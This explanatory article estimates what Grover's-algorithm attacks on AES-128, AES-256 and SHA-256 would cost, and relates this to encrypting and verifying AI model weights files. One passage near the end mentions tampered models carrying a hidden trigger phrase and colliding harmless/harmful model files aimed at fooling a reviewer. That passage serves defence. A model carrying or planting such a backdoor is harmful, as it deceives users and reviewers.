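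Within a run, each query adds to the amplitude of the correct answer, and the chance of measuring that answer is the square of its amplitude, so a run of q queries succeeds with probability proportional to q²/N. Across separate runs, only the probabilities add. The attacker therefore needs on the order of N/q² runs of q queries each, or N/q queries in total. Parallel machines incur the same penalty, because dividing the runs among them does not change the total number of queries.

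Even at an unrealistically fast one iteration per microsecond, a single quantum computer running Grover's algorithm would take about 460,000 years to find a 128-bit AES key. To finish in ten years, an attacker would need about 2.1 billion such machines, each able to maintain its quantum state for the whole decade.

If the keys are split among machines, a machine that fails loses only its own share of the search, but its replacement needs another ten years to redo that share. If machines lost their state at random once a year on average, only about 1 in 22,000 would last the decade. The attacker would do better to plan for one-year runs, even though they would require ten times as many iterations in total.

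It is uncertain how long a quantum computer could keep running. Jaques argues that qubit noise is not the real constraint, because error correction suppresses errors exponentially as the grid of physical qubits behind each logical qubit gets wider. Sarah D. and Peter C. are also concerned with the rest of the machine, including the classical hardware that supports the processor, which has to run throughout without failing or stopping for maintenance. Widening the grid presumably wouldn't preserve the quantum state through a power failure.

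According to Jaques, the real constraint is that secrets don't stay valuable forever. An attacker who spent ten years searching for the key to a weights file would get a ten-year-old model.

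## What an attack on AES-256 would cost

A Grover search for a 256-bit key takes about 2^127.7 iterations, each of which runs AES as a quantum circuit. The number of years and machines needed depends on how long the circuit takes to run, how many qubits it uses, and how much extra hardware is needed to keep those qubits free of errors.

### AES as a reversible circuit

Apart from measurement, every operation on a quantum computer has to be reversible, so its output must always determine its input. The CNOT gate computes XOR reversibly by flipping one qubit if another is 1, and applying it again undoes the change. AND alone isn't reversible, because an output of 0 could come from three different pairs of inputs. Quantum circuits use the Toffoli gate to compute it, which flips a third qubit if the first two are both 1. If the third qubit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other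 two, which keep their values.

Most of AES is easy to build as a quantum circuit. In the circuit that Grassl and colleagues designed, shifting the rows takes no gates, because the designer can relabel the qubits instead. Adding a round key takes 128 CNOT gates, which can all run at once, and mixing a column takes 277. Only the byte substitution needs Toffoli gates. Ordinary software can look up each byte in a table, but the quantum circuit calculates the result from the formula behind the table, which takes a reciprocal in a number system with 256 elements. This requires eight multiplications of 64 Toffoli gates each, or 512 per byte.

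The circuit also has to clear its working space by running steps backwards, a procedure called uncomputing. Each of the 14 rounds of AES-256 writes its result to 128 qubits, which would require 1,792 qubits if none were reused. Grassl and colleagues reduced this to 640 by stopping after rounds 5, 9 and 12 to uncompute earlier rounds and reuse their qubits. This adds 144 byte substitutions to the 224 that do the encrypting and the 52 that derive the round keys, for a total of 420 per encryption.

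The finished circuit uses 1,336 qubits and has 130,929 layers of gates. To test a key on five blocks of plaintext, Grassl and colleagues run five copies in parallel, then run them all backwards. Each iteration therefore needs 6,681 qubits and about 262,000 layers. The oracle contains about 2.2 million Toffoli gates, and the reflection that follows it adds only 2,024 more.

### Depth and width

The depth of a circuit is the number of layers it runs in sequence, and its width is the number of qubits it uses. The full search by Grassl and colleagues has a width of 6,681 and a depth of about 2^145.7. The real obstacle is the depth, since the width is surprisingly small. Jaques warns that someone who looks only at qubit counts like this one and the pace of hardware announcements could easily conclude that AES is almost within reach.

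Later designs are much shallower. Sarah D. and Peter C. base their estimates on a circuit by Jang and colleagues (2022) that encrypts one block with AES-256 in 1,025 layers, using 4,036 qubits. They assume that a whole iteration takes no more layers than this, since careful design can avoid most of the delay from uncomputing. A search without interruption then has a depth of

2^127.7 × 1,025 ≈ 2^137.7 layers.

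A basic cycle time of 200 nanoseconds is plausible for a future machine. If each layer of the circuit took one cycle, the search would last about 1.8 × 10^27 years, or 130 quadrillion times the age of the universe.

There are two common ways to measure the resources such a computation needs. One is to count gates, which leaves out idle qubits. The other is to multiply the circuit's depth by its width, which counts every qubit in every layer. Jaques and colleagues consider the second measure more realistic for machines with error correction, because idle qubits need correcting too.

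### The limit on depth

Nobody can wait 10^27 years, so an attacker would have to split the search among many machines. The number of machines depends on how long each one can run. NIST dealt with this in 2016 in its call for new public-key methods, for which key search on AES is the yardstick. It introduced a parameter called MAXDEPTH, the longest sequence of quantum gates an attacker is assumed able to run, and suggested a range of values:

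- **2^40** is roughly the number of gates that the quantum computers then envisaged could run in sequence in a year. This works out to one gate every 29 microseconds.
- **2^64** is roughly what an ordinary computer can run in sequence in ten years, at 17 trillionths of a second per gate.
- **2^96** is roughly what qubits the size of atoms could run in a thousand years if signals passed between them at the speed of light. Each gate would take 4 × 10^−19 seconds, in which light travels about the width of an atom. Jaques says flatly that nobody will ever build such a machine.

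NIST also gave a formula for the number of gates in an attack. Suppose an unbroken search has G gates and a depth D that is x times MAXDEPTH. Because of the penalty for parallel search, the attacker needs x² machines, each running 1/x of the gates. The total is therefore x times G, or

total gates = G × D / MAXDEPTH.

With the figures from Grassl and colleagues, this gives 2^298/MAXDEPTH for AES-256. Jaques and colleagues later built a better circuit and proposed replacing NIST's figure with 2^285/MAXDEPTH.

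| Gates to break AES-256 | MAXDEPTH = 2^40 | MAXDEPTH = 2^64 | MAXDEPTH = 2^96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's 2016 table | 2^258 | 2^234 | 2^202 |
| Revised estimate, 2019 | 2^245.5 | 2^221.5 | 2^190.5 |

The revision lowers the estimate by about 13 bits, a factor of several thousand. Roughly 7 of those bits come from the shallower circuit and 3.5 from using fewer gates per encryption. The rest comes from testing one block of plaintext instead of five, which is enough when so many machines share the keys. (With MAXDEPTH at 2^96 there are fewer machines, and the estimate includes a second block.)

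NIST's three depth values are far apart. At 200 nanoseconds per cycle, a depth of 2^40 takes two and a half days, while 2^64 takes 117,000 years. Sarah D. and Peter C. therefore suggest two values in between, 2^48 (1.8 years) and 2^56 (457 years). A depth of 2^48 seems the most relevant to someone who wants to use a stolen model.

With that limit and perfect qubits, each machine has time for 2^38 iterations, and the attack needs 2^179.3 machines.

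### Error correction

Sarah D. and Peter C. put the error rate of the best superconducting hardware at around one in a thousand operations. If a machine runs 4,036 qubits for 2^48 cycles, an error could occur at about 10^18 points, and a single uncorrected error can ruin the run.

Error correction spreads the information in one logical qubit over many physical qubits, the noisy devices that engineers actually build. The surface code arranges them in a square grid of d × d data qubits. Between these sit another d² − 1 qubits, which the machine measures over and over to detect errors without reading the data itself. The width d is called the code distance. If the physical error rate p is below a threshold of about 1%, a wider grid makes the logical qubit more reliable. Sarah D. and Peter C. use the formula

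logical error rate = 0.1 × (p/0.01)^((d+1)/2).

They set p at 10^−4, which they call an optimistic estimate for the near term. Increasing d by 2 then makes errors 100 times rarer. A grid 15 qubits wide has a logical error rate of 10^−17, so a run would have about 11 errors. At a width of 17, the rate falls to 10^−19 and most runs finish without an error. Each logical qubit then consists of 577 physical qubits.

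The code also slows the machine down. A reliable operation on logical qubits takes d measurement cycles, so each layer of the circuit takes 3.4 microseconds instead of 0.2. Each machine therefore completes 17 times fewer iterations before it reaches the depth limit. The number of machines required grows with the square of that factor, from 2^179.3 to 2^187.5. By the same formula, a single machine with no depth limit would need a code distance of around 45, which would lengthen its search from 1.8 × 10^27 years to about 8 × 10^28.

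Toffoli gates cause a further problem because they are built from simpler gates, including several T gates, and the surface code has no direct way to apply a T gate to a logical qubit. For each T gate, the machine has to prepare an extra qubit in a particular state, called a magic state, and use it up. Freshly made magic states are too noisy, so the machine purifies them by distillation, which turns 15 noisy states into one better one. If each noisy state has an error rate of p, the result has an error rate of about 10p³.

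For AES-256 with a depth limit of 2^48, each machine performs about 2 × 10^15 T gates, so its magic states need an error rate below about 5 × 10^−16. One round of distillation lowers the error rate to roughly 10^−10 and a second lowers it to roughly 10^−29, provided the distillation hardware adds no errors. Sarah D. and Peter C. estimate the corresponding number of gates for breaking RSA with Shor's algorithm at only about 10^8.

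Most of the machine's qubits are used for distillation. In the more efficient of the two designs, a magic-state factory has about 19,000 physical qubits, and each machine needs about 480 factories to keep up with the circuit. That comes to about 9 million qubits for making magic states, compared with 2.3 million for the search itself.

### The size of the attack

An attack on AES-256 that finishes in 1.8 years would take 2^187.5 machines and about 2^211 (3.3 × 10^63) physical qubits. The Sun contains roughly 10^57 atoms, so even if each qubit were a single atom, the attacker would need the atoms of about three million Suns.

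Distance would also be a problem because, as Jaques and colleagues point out, machines laid out on a flat surface have to send their results across it. If each qubit were 2 microns wide, a size Jaques uses for illustration, a flat array of 2^211 qubits would measure 12 billion light-years on each side. The key would take billions of years to travel from the machine that found it to the attacker. Stacking the machines in layers would shorten the distances, but the attacker would still need enough material to build them.

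An attack would also need a minimum amount of energy, because error correction is irreversible and any irreversible operation uses at least a certain amount of energy (Landauer's law). Jaques uses this law to calculate a lower limit on the energy needed to attack shorter keys. Scaling his figures up to AES-256 with a depth of 2^40 gives at least 2^184 joules, about what 200 billion Suns emit over ten billion years.

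Sarah D. and Peter C. estimate that the attack would take 2^249.8 qubit-cycles, where one qubit-cycle is one logical qubit running for one measurement cycle. That number is only about 74 times smaller than 2^256, the number of keys an ordinary search would have to go through. If the attacker wanted the key within two and a half days, the total would rise to 2^257.7, more than the number of keys.

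There is reason to think that a qubit cycle takes about as much work as an ordinary test of a key. After each cycle, conventional electronics has to work out from the measurements which errors have occurred. Sarah D. and Peter C. cite an estimate that this takes about as much computation per logical qubit as one call to a block cipher. The qubits that run the search, excluding the factories, would go through 2^247.5 such cycles, while an ordinary key search needs 2^255 AES encryptions on average. The conventional electronics alone would therefore do about 1/180 of the work of an ordinary search, and the attacker would also have to pay for the qubits.

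### Why depth matters more than width

Designers can't change the number of keys or the time an attacker is willing to wait, but they can look for better AES circuits. If one iteration has depth D and width W, each machine completes MAXDEPTH/D iterations, and the number of machines grows with D². Multiplying the machines by their width and running time gives

cost = (π/4)² × 2^256 × D² × W / MAXDEPTH.

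The circuit's designer should therefore minimize depth² × width. Halving the width halves this product, while halving the depth quarters it.

Jaques and colleagues give two circuits for AES-256 that differ in how they implement the MixColumns step. One has a depth of 3,353 and uses 2,425 qubits, and the other has a depth of 1,955 and uses 4,089 qubits. Their depth × width is almost equal. In an attack with a depth limit, however, using the narrower circuit makes the total depth × width about 74% higher, even though that circuit has 40% fewer qubits.

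Grassl and colleagues had aimed for few qubits, which left a lot of room for improvement. Jaques and colleagues achieved most of that improvement by using more qubits to avoid delays and using a more efficient circuit for the byte substitution. Jang and colleagues then nearly halved the depth again.

| AES-256 circuit | Depth | Logical qubits | Depth² × width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grassl and others, 2015 | 130,929 | 1,336 | 2^44.4 |
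| Jaques and others, 2019 | 1,955 | 4,089 | 2^33.9 |
| Jang and others, 2022 | 1,025 | 4,036 | 2^32.0 |

The first improvement saved 10.5 bits and the second only 1.9. *Quantum Circuit Synthesis for AES with Low DW-cost* (Liao and Luo, 2025) reported a circuit for AES-256 whose depth × width is at least 45% below that of earlier designs, a saving of about 0.9 bits. This result doesn't fit in the table because Liao and Luo measure depth differently. The figures Valsorda quotes for their AES-128 circuit count only T gates towards the depth. Valsorda estimates that this circuit saves 7.5 bits over the one by Grassl and colleagues and 1.5 bits over the one by Jaques and colleagues. He notes that it may not be the best circuit for an attack, because Liao and Luo minimised depth × width and not depth² × width.

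Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2025) redesigned the byte substitution, one component of the AES circuit, and compared it with a circuit from 2023. Their version reduces depth × width by 45.2% if all gates count towards the depth, but by only 2.3% if only T gates count. Since T gates need far more resources than the other gates in a surface code, the smaller figure is probably closer to what an attacker would gain.

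Other researchers still aim for the fewest qubits, because early quantum computers will not have many. In *Quantum circuit for implementing AES S-box with low costs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025) report that the number needed for AES-128 fell from 984 in 2016 to 270 in 2022, and they reduce it to 264. Their circuit for AES-256 needs just under 400, barely more than the 384 it takes to hold the key and one block of data. That is about a tenth of the width of the circuit by Jang and colleagues. But a circuit this narrow makes the attack more expensive if it is more than about 3.2 times as deep as theirs, and narrow circuits are usually much deeper because they must repeatedly clear and reuse the same qubits.

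Even a circuit that carried out all 14 rounds of AES-256 in a single layer, on only 384 qubits, would reduce the work of the attack by a factor of only about 2^23. No such circuit can exist, because each round depends on the result of the one before. With this circuit, perfect qubits and a depth limit of 2^48, the attack would still take 2^216 qubit cycles.

These circuit figures are less certain than their precision suggests. Jaques points out that the designs ignore much of what happens in a real surface code, where moving qubits takes space and even a CNOT gate requires a complicated arrangement. If surface codes remain the standard, the estimates are too low. If another code replaces them, designers have probably been optimising for the wrong gates. That could shift the result by several bits in either direction, but hardly by dozens.

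### Faster gates and better codes

The assumed cycle time of 200 nanoseconds is shorter than current machines achieve. Google's Sycamore processor took about a microsecond per cycle, and an ion-trap machine from Honeywell took 200 milliseconds. Future machines could be much faster than assumed, though, and their error rates could be lower. The table shows what an attacker would need to break AES-256 in the same 1.8 years under increasingly generous assumptions.

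| Assumption | Machines | Qubits | Cost in qubit cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ns cycle, physical error rate 10^−4 | 2^187.5 | 2^211.0 | 2^249.8 |
| 200 ns cycle, physical error rate 10^−6 | 2^185.6 | 2^205.8 | 2^246.5 |
| 200 ns cycle, no errors at all | 2^179.3 | 2^191.3 | 2^239.3 |
| 0.2 ns cycle, no errors at all | 2^159.3 | 2^171.3 | 2^229.3 |

An error rate of 10^−6, which is out of reach for now, would reduce the number of qubits by a factor of about 37, but the attack would still need about as many qubits as there are atoms in 80,000 Suns. Better error-correcting codes would also help somewhat. Sarah D. and Peter C. mention a recent variant of the surface code that needs two to three times fewer physical qubits for computations of about 10^8 operations, and its advantage seems to grow for longer computations. But no code can reduce the number of qubits below what the attack would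 need if qubits were perfect, which is still more than the number of atoms in three Suns.

Making the gates a thousand times faster raises the possible depth from 2^48 to about 2^58. This reduces the total computation by a factor of a thousand and the number of machines by a factor of a million. With error correction, the attack would still need roughly 2^192 physical qubits, several times the number of atoms in the Sun. With perfect qubits at the same speed, it would need about as many qubits as there are atoms in a few dozen Earths.

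It is also doubtful whether speed and reliability can improve together. Faster measurement of a superconducting qubit can be less precise, and the conventional electronics would have to find the errors a thousand times faster as well. Sarah D. and Peter C. think that even a depth of 2^64 would be difficult to reach.

To test the conclusion another way, suppose an attacker owns a billion error-free quantum computers, a large but imaginable number, and is willing to wait ten years. Each machine would have to run 2^112.7 iterations, or about 2^122.7 layers. That leaves less than 4 × 10^−29 seconds for each layer, during which light travels less than a hundred-thousandth of the width of a proton.

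For AES-256, it therefore hardly matters which hardware forecast is right. A 2017 report for the European standards body ETSI also concluded that 256-bit ciphers would remain secure against Grover's algorithm. Sarah D. and Peter C. describe the report's assumptions about circuits, error correction and hardware speed as very conservative.

### Compared with breaking an elliptic curve

Breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve with Shor's algorithm would take far fewer gates. Valsorda cites an estimate by Babbush and colleagues (2026) of 70 million gates, or about 2^26, which would take around 12 minutes at 10 microseconds per gate. By the revised formula, an attack on AES-256 with a depth limit of 2^48 takes 2^237 gates, which is 2^211 times as many. A single machine with no depth limit would avoid the parallel penalty but still need about 2^148.5 gates, or 2^122 times as many as the elliptic curve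 attack. The two estimates may not count exactly the same kinds of gates, but the gap is too large for that to matter in practice.

Each machine attacking AES-256 would have between 11 and 12 million physical qubits. Sarah D. and Peter C. cite an earlier estimate that a similar machine, with 13 million physical qubits, could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in a day. In 1.8 years, a machine of about that size could break about 650 such keys, one after another. If it spent the same time on its share of an AES-256 search, its chance of finding the key would be about 1 in 3 × 10^56.

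## Whether 128-bit keys are enough

AES-256 has an enormous margin, but plenty of existing software and hardware uses AES-128. According to a common rule, quantum computers halve a key's bits of security, which would leave AES-128 with only 64 "quantum bits of security". *The Current State of Encryption Capabilities 2026* (2026), a white paper from the company MTSI, applies this rule to AES-256 and gets an effective security of 2^128, which is still out of reach, so the rule does little harm there. For AES-128, however, the 65,536 ordinary processors in Valsorda's example could search the resulting 2^64 keys in 16 days.

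### What the halving rule counts

The rule counts how many times the attacker has to run the test function. By that count, AES-128 has about 64 bits of security, since a Grover search takes about 2^63.7 iterations. But the count leaves out the gates, qubits and time that each iteration needs.

Jaques gives an example of how such counts can mislead. Grassl and colleagues estimated that a search for an AES-128 key would take about 2^86 gates on only 2,953 qubits. The Bitcoin network computes about 2^69 hashes per second, or 2^86 in 36 hours. Jaques calls the seemingly reasonable conclusion that AES-128 will soon be broken "completely incorrect". The comparison fails because Grover iterations have to run in sequence, while Bitcoin machines all work at once.

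### Valsorda's calculation

*Cryptologist Finds AES-128 Likely Safe From Quantum Attack* (The Quantum Insider, April 2026) covers a post in which Valsorda worked out what the attack would require. He assumes that a quantum computer can run one gate per microsecond and that the attacker will wait ten years, so each machine can run about 2^48 gates in sequence.

For the oracle he uses Liao and Luo's AES-128 circuit, which has 232 layers of T gates and 724 logical qubits. If x machines share the keys, each can finish in time when

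(π/4) × √(2^128 / x) × 232 = 2^48.

This gives x ≈ 2^47, or about 140 trillion quantum computers. Multiplying the depth of each run by the number of qubits and the number of machines gives the total cost:

2^48 × 724 × 2^47 ≈ 2^104.5.

That is about 41 bits more than the 2^63.7 iterations of an undivided search. Of those bits, 17 come from the size of the circuit, because each iteration occupies 724 qubits for 232 layers. The other 23.5 come from dividing the search among 2^47 machines.

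An attacker could avoid the penalty by using one machine, but at 232 microseconds per iteration the search would take about 100 million years.

Most of his assumptions favour the attacker:

- Published estimates for an error-corrected T gate range from a few microseconds to tens of microseconds. At 10 microseconds, the attack would need 100 times as many machines.
- Only T gates count towards the depth, so all other gates take no time.
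- Every machine runs for ten years without a power cut or a lost quantum state.
- The logical qubits are perfect, and the physical qubits behind them cost nothing.

A better AES circuit would help the attacker. Valsorda thinks there is little left to gain, since the circuit's depth and width contribute only 17 bits to the cost. The possible saving is somewhat larger, because depth counts twice when time is limited, which brings the circuit's contribution to about 25 bits. But even an impossible circuit that ran AES-128 in a single layer, using only the 256 qubits that hold the key and one block, would leave a cost of 2^87.

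Valsorda also compares the attack with breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve, which takes about 2^26 gates, and finds AES-128 2^78.5 times as hard to break. He multiplies circuit depth by qubits for AES-128 but counts only gates for the elliptic curve. If the elliptic-curve attack used a thousand logical qubits, measuring both attacks the same way would reduce the ratio by at most a factor of 2^10, to about 2^68.

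### Adding error correction

Jaques reached the same conclusion in a 2024 talk, using a stricter time limit and a different circuit. His figures come from Jang and colleagues, who estimate that a search for an AES-128 key with a depth limit of 2^40 would take 2^116 gates and 2^80 logical qubits. Valsorda's attack uses about 2^56.5 logical qubits, mainly because it allows more time. Cutting the depth from 2^48 to 2^40 multiplies the number of machines by 2^16.

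Jaques then accounts for error correction. In his example, each logical qubit is a surface-code grid 36 qubits wide, with about 2 × 36² physical qubits, and a reliable operation takes 36 measurement cycles. Maintaining one logical qubit for one layer therefore takes 2 × 36³ physical operations, or a little over 2^16. Maintaining 2^80 logical qubits for 2^40 layers takes at least 2^136 physical operations.

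An ordinary search for the same key takes about 2^143 operations. Grover's algorithm would therefore reduce the attacker's work by a factor of at most about 128, and only if an operation on a quantum computer took no more resources than one on an ordinary chip.

| What the estimate counts for AES-128 | Longest run | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Grover iterations | No limit | 2^63.7 |
| T-gate layers × logical qubits (Valsorda) | 2^48 layers | 2^104.5 |
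| Logical gates (Jaques, from Jang and others) | 2^40 layers | 2^116 |
| Surface-code operations (Jaques) | 2^40 layers | 2^136 |
| Operations in an ordinary search | No limit | 2^143 |

So "quantum bits of security" could mean 64 or 136 for the same cipher. The phrase is of little use without a unit of work and a time limit.

Jaques thinks Grover's algorithm will not break AES-128 in our lifetimes and probably never will. By his figures, the attack would need about 3 × 10^27 physical qubits. At 2 microns each, they would cover an area 25 times the Earth's surface.

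However, the security of AES-128 depends on engineering limits in a way that the security of AES-256 does not. Jaques calculates that the laws of physics require at least 2^55 joules for the attack on AES-128, about what a nuclear power station produces in a year. He expects the real figure to be orders of magnitude higher, but a government could supply the minimum. For AES-256, the minimum is more energy than billions of Suns emit in their lifetimes.

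The same difference appears for the hypothetical attacker with a billion error-free quantum computers and ten years. To break AES-256, each machine would have to run each layer of gates in less than 4 × 10^−29 seconds. To break AES-128 with Liao and Luo's circuit, it would have about 3 nanoseconds per layer, which is some 30 times faster than a single gate on today's superconducting qubits, before any error correction. It seems very unlikely that anyone will build a billion such machines, but no law of physics clearly forbids it.

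### What NIST and the BSI recommend

NIST sorts post-quantum public-key methods into five security categories by comparing them with its symmetric standards. A method belongs in Category 1 if breaking it takes at least as much work as a key search on AES-128. Categories 3 and 5 use key searches on AES-192 and AES-256, while Categories 2 and 4 use collision searches on hash functions. AES-128 is in Category 1 by definition.

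The definition alone doesn't show that AES-128 is safe, because a benchmark can be set too low. But NIST also addressed the question in a 2018 FAQ entry that Valsorda quotes. It said that Grover's algorithm will quite likely give "little or no advantage in attacking AES" and that AES-128 will remain secure for decades. NIST also said that applications can keep using 128-bit, 192-bit or 256-bit keys, and that it will issue guidance if it foresees a need to change.

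In the same answer, NIST says it expects AES-192 and AES-256 to remain safe for a very long time even if quantum computers turn out to be much cheaper than anticipated, but it doesn't say this about AES-128.

NIST's plan for the transition has not changed this advice. The draft, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), proposed deprecating the vulnerable public-key methods after 2030 and disallowing them after 2035. According to the draft, NIST believes that all its approved symmetric methods with at least 128 bits of classical security meet at least Category 1. In March 2026, Regenscheid confirmed that these methods would stay approved. NIST finalised the plan on 27 October 2026, and MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports the same position on symmetric methods.

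Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) also recommends AES-128, AES-192 and AES-256 for new systems. Valsorda notes that the BSI is less definite than NIST about Grover's algorithm and mentions it only in passing. The BSI treats public-key methods with more urgency, and recommends using classical key agreement on its own only until the end of 2031.

### Why the NSA requires 256 bits

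The US National Security Agency (NSA), by contrast, requires 256-bit AES keys for national security systems, such as those that handle classified information or military command. The requirement applies at every classification level and is part of the rules known as CNSA 2.0, which NSA explains in *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024). NSA says it isn't using the rules to dictate to anyone else.

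Valsorda argues that this requirement is unrelated to quantum computers. An earlier NSA suite required 256-bit security for Top Secret information, and CNSA 2.0 applies a single high security level to everything so that vendors don't have to support several. He also points out that if NSA believed in the halving rule, it would need a cipher with a 512-bit key to keep 256 bits of security, and AES has no 512-bit version.

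NSA's FAQ supports part of this argument. In practice, NSA rejects the halving rule. The FAQ calls the symmetric algorithms in CNSA 2.0 quantum-resistant and describes them as essentially the same as those in the previous suite. But NSA doesn't endorse AES-128. The FAQ says symmetric algorithms are secure "provided the key size is sufficiently large", without saying whether 128 bits is enough, and NSA has declined to adopt NIST's new lightweight ciphers because their target security is well below that of AES-256.

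The requirement seems unlikely to change soon. Stern (2026) still listed AES-256 when presenting the suite in March and expected no major revisions during the transition. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions about Post-Quantum Cryptography* records an update to NSA's FAQ in October 2026. In December, NSA told operators to prioritize CNSA 2.0, which becomes mandatory for most new purchases on 1 January 2027.

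### Attacks on many keys at once

All these estimates assume the attacker wants one particular key. An attacker who has collected encrypted files from many owners may be happy to open any one of them.

Suppose a million owners (about 2^20) have each encrypted the same known block under their own 128-bit key. A classical attacker encrypts that block under a candidate key and looks for the result in a list of the million ciphertexts. Each trial tests the candidate against every owner's key, so the attacker can expect to find one of the keys after about 2^108 trials instead of 2^128.

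A quantum attacker benefits too, because they only have to search a millionth of the possible keys, which will contain one of the right ones on average. In Valsorda's calculation, this would reduce the number of machines from 2^47 to 2^27, or 134 million, and the total work from 2^104.5 to 2^84.5.

The real saving would be smaller, because the oracle has to compare each result with a million ciphertexts inside the quantum circuit. That comparison would probably need far more hardware than the AES circuit.

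The attack also requires all the owners to have run AES on the same input block. In counter mode, this input includes a nonce, a value that the software uses only once with a given key. If every file has its own random nonce, the input blocks differ and the attacker has to run AES separately for each file. Valsorda says that TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, keeps a large security margin with AES-128 because of how it handles nonces.

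File encryption software doesn't always do this. A program that creates a new key for every file can start each nonce at zero and still be safe from ordinary attacks on a single file. But its files then share the same counter blocks, and weights files also have predictable headers. With 128-bit keys, this would give an attacker the conditions for a search across many files.

Attacking many keys at once is less useful to a thief who wants a particular model. If a developer splits the weights into 1,000 files with separate keys, the attacker can find the first key with about a thousandth of the work, but that key unlocks only a thousandth of the model. For AES-256 the issue hardly matters, since even with a million targets, an attacker without a quantum computer would need about 2^236 trials.

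### The case for 256 bits

The NSA has good reason to want a large margin. It says in its FAQ that national security systems stay in use for a long time, and that their data may need protection for decades afterward.

This applies less to model weights, which lose much of their commercial value when better models appear. But a model that could help someone build a weapon might remain dangerous long after customers stop paying for it.

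A longer key also protects against implementation mistakes and new attacks. If someone found a weakness in AES that made a key search a billion times (2^30) faster, a classical attack on AES-128 would take about 2^98 trials, a thin margin for a secret that has to last. The same speedup would leave about 2^226 trials for AES-256. A leak of 30 key bits through faulty hardware would have a similar effect. The two ciphers differ in more than key length, so a real weakness might not affect both equally, but the extra bits give the owner more time to react.

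Using AES-256 instead of AES-128 adds little overhead in a new system. AES-256 runs 40% more rounds per block. If a server encrypts two gigabytes per second with AES-128, encrypting a one-terabyte weights file takes a little over eight minutes. With AES-256 it would take less than 12, even if the cipher were the only bottleneck.

Valsorda is sceptical of 256-bit security levels, which he places "somewhere between a comfort blanket and numerology", but he wishes all ciphers took 256-bit keys because that would make protocols easier to design. He objects to replacing 128-bit keys that already work.

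### The cost of changing existing systems

Lengthening symmetric keys takes engineers' time away from replacing the public-key methods that Shor's algorithm breaks. Valsorda points out that the two jobs rarely overlap. In TLS, for example, changing the key exchange and signatures has little to do with changing the cipher. An open protocol also needs the developers of many independent software libraries to agree on a target, and he expects disagreement if some of them adopt stricter rules because they misunderstand Grover's algorithm.

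The public-key transition is already a big enough job. NIST says that past changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years from standard to full use. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, NSA asked operators in December 2026 to inventory their public-key algorithms, digital signatures and firmware checks, and to prioritize firmware signatures and hardware that they may be unable to update later.

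The advisory came two days after Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's new standards for key exchange and signatures. Both standards rely on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which AES does not use. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic sees no practical break but is somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long term. Valsorda had already explained that engineers choose larger versions of the two standards in case attacks on them improve, and that he knew of no similar worry about AES.

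Most of Valsorda's objections are weaker for a developer's own weights files, because the developer controls both the encryption and decryption software and doesn't have to agree on a cipher with anyone else. New files might as well use AES-256. Re-encrypting old files also takes fairly little effort, but it doesn't protect copies that someone has already stolen, and it shouldn't delay work on the public-key steps.

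### 128-bit keys in memory encryption

Hardware is harder to change. Some processors encrypt their memory with 128-bit AES keys, and the owner can't lengthen them because the chip's circuits fix their size. When such a processor loads a model, it decrypts the AES-256 file and writes the weights to memory under the 128-bit key. That memory may also hold the 256-bit data key. By Barker and Barker's weakest-process rule, an attacker who records the encrypted memory has to overcome only 128 bits of security.

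For the reasons above, 128-bit keys should still be enough against Grover's algorithm. The attacker would also have to capture the contents of the memory while the machine is running, which usually requires physical access. An attacker with that access would look for a flaw in the chip or try to get its keys rather than build the 140 trillion quantum computers needed to search for them.

A developer has little reason to replace hardware that encrypts memory with 128-bit keys because of Grover's algorithm alone. For new machines, 256-bit memory encryption is the better choice if it costs little more. On national security systems, however, CNSA 2.0 does not allow a developer to use 128-bit AES keys unless NSA has given specific written guidance.

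## Hash functions and the integrity of a weights file

Encryption keeps weights secret, but whoever loads them also needs to know that nobody has altered them. A tampered model might behave normally until a particular phrase in its input triggers hidden behaviour. The usual check compares the file's hash with the one the developer published, so to pass it an attacker needs a different file with the same hash.

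### Preimages, second preimages and collisions

A preimage attack, which looks for any input that produces a given fingerprint, wouldn't reveal secret weights. There are about 2^(8 × 10^12) possible one-terabyte files and only 2^256 fingerprints, so the search would almost certainly return a meaningless file with the same fingerprint. Preimage attacks are a greater threat when the hashed secret is short, such as a password or a key.

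In a second-preimage attack, the attacker has a file and looks for a different one with the same fingerprint. Someone who has broken into a download server needs a second preimage to replace a published model without changing its fingerprint.

A collision is any two inputs that share a fingerprint. It is easier to find than a match for a given file because the attacker chooses both inputs. A dishonest supplier could prepare a harmless model and a harmful one that collide, send the harmless one to a reviewer, and deliver the harmful one after the reviewer has approved the fingerprint. Collisions don't help an attacker replace a file that an honest developer has already released.

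### Searching for a second preimage

SHA-256 reads a file in blocks of 512 bits and carries a 256-bit internal state from each block to the next. The attacker can make the harmful changes first and leave about 256 bits near the end of the file free to vary. A few dozen weights out of billions contain that many bits, and small changes to them would hardly affect the model. An ordinary computer hashes everything before those weights once, so the quantum circuit has to process only the last block or two for each candidate ending, even if the file is a terabyte long.

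Grover's algorithm needs about (π/4) × 2^128 iterations to find an ending that makes the hashes match, while an ordinary search needs about 2^256 hashes. *Estimating the cost of generic quantum pre-image attacks on SHA-2 and SHA-3* (Amy, Di Matteo and colleagues, 2016) calculates what those iterations would require on a machine with surface-code error correction. It assumes a one-block input, so the estimate roughly applies to a weights file too.

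| | SHA-256 | SHA3-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits in the hash circuit | 2,402 | 3,200 |
| Sequential layers of T gates per hash | 70,400 | 432 |
| Magic-state factories | 1 | 294 |
| Logical qubits including factories | 2^12.6 | 2^20 |
| Surface-code cycles for the search | 2^153.8 | 2^146.5 |
| Logical qubits × cycles | 2^166.4 | 2^166.5 |

The SHA-256 circuit adds 32-bit numbers, and the carries in each addition force most of its T gates to run one after another. The circuit for SHA3-256, which belongs to a newer family of hash functions, has no such additions, so more than a thousand of its T gates can run at once if there are enough factories to supply them. The totals for the two circuits are almost the same, at about 2^38 (275 billion) times the number of iterations.

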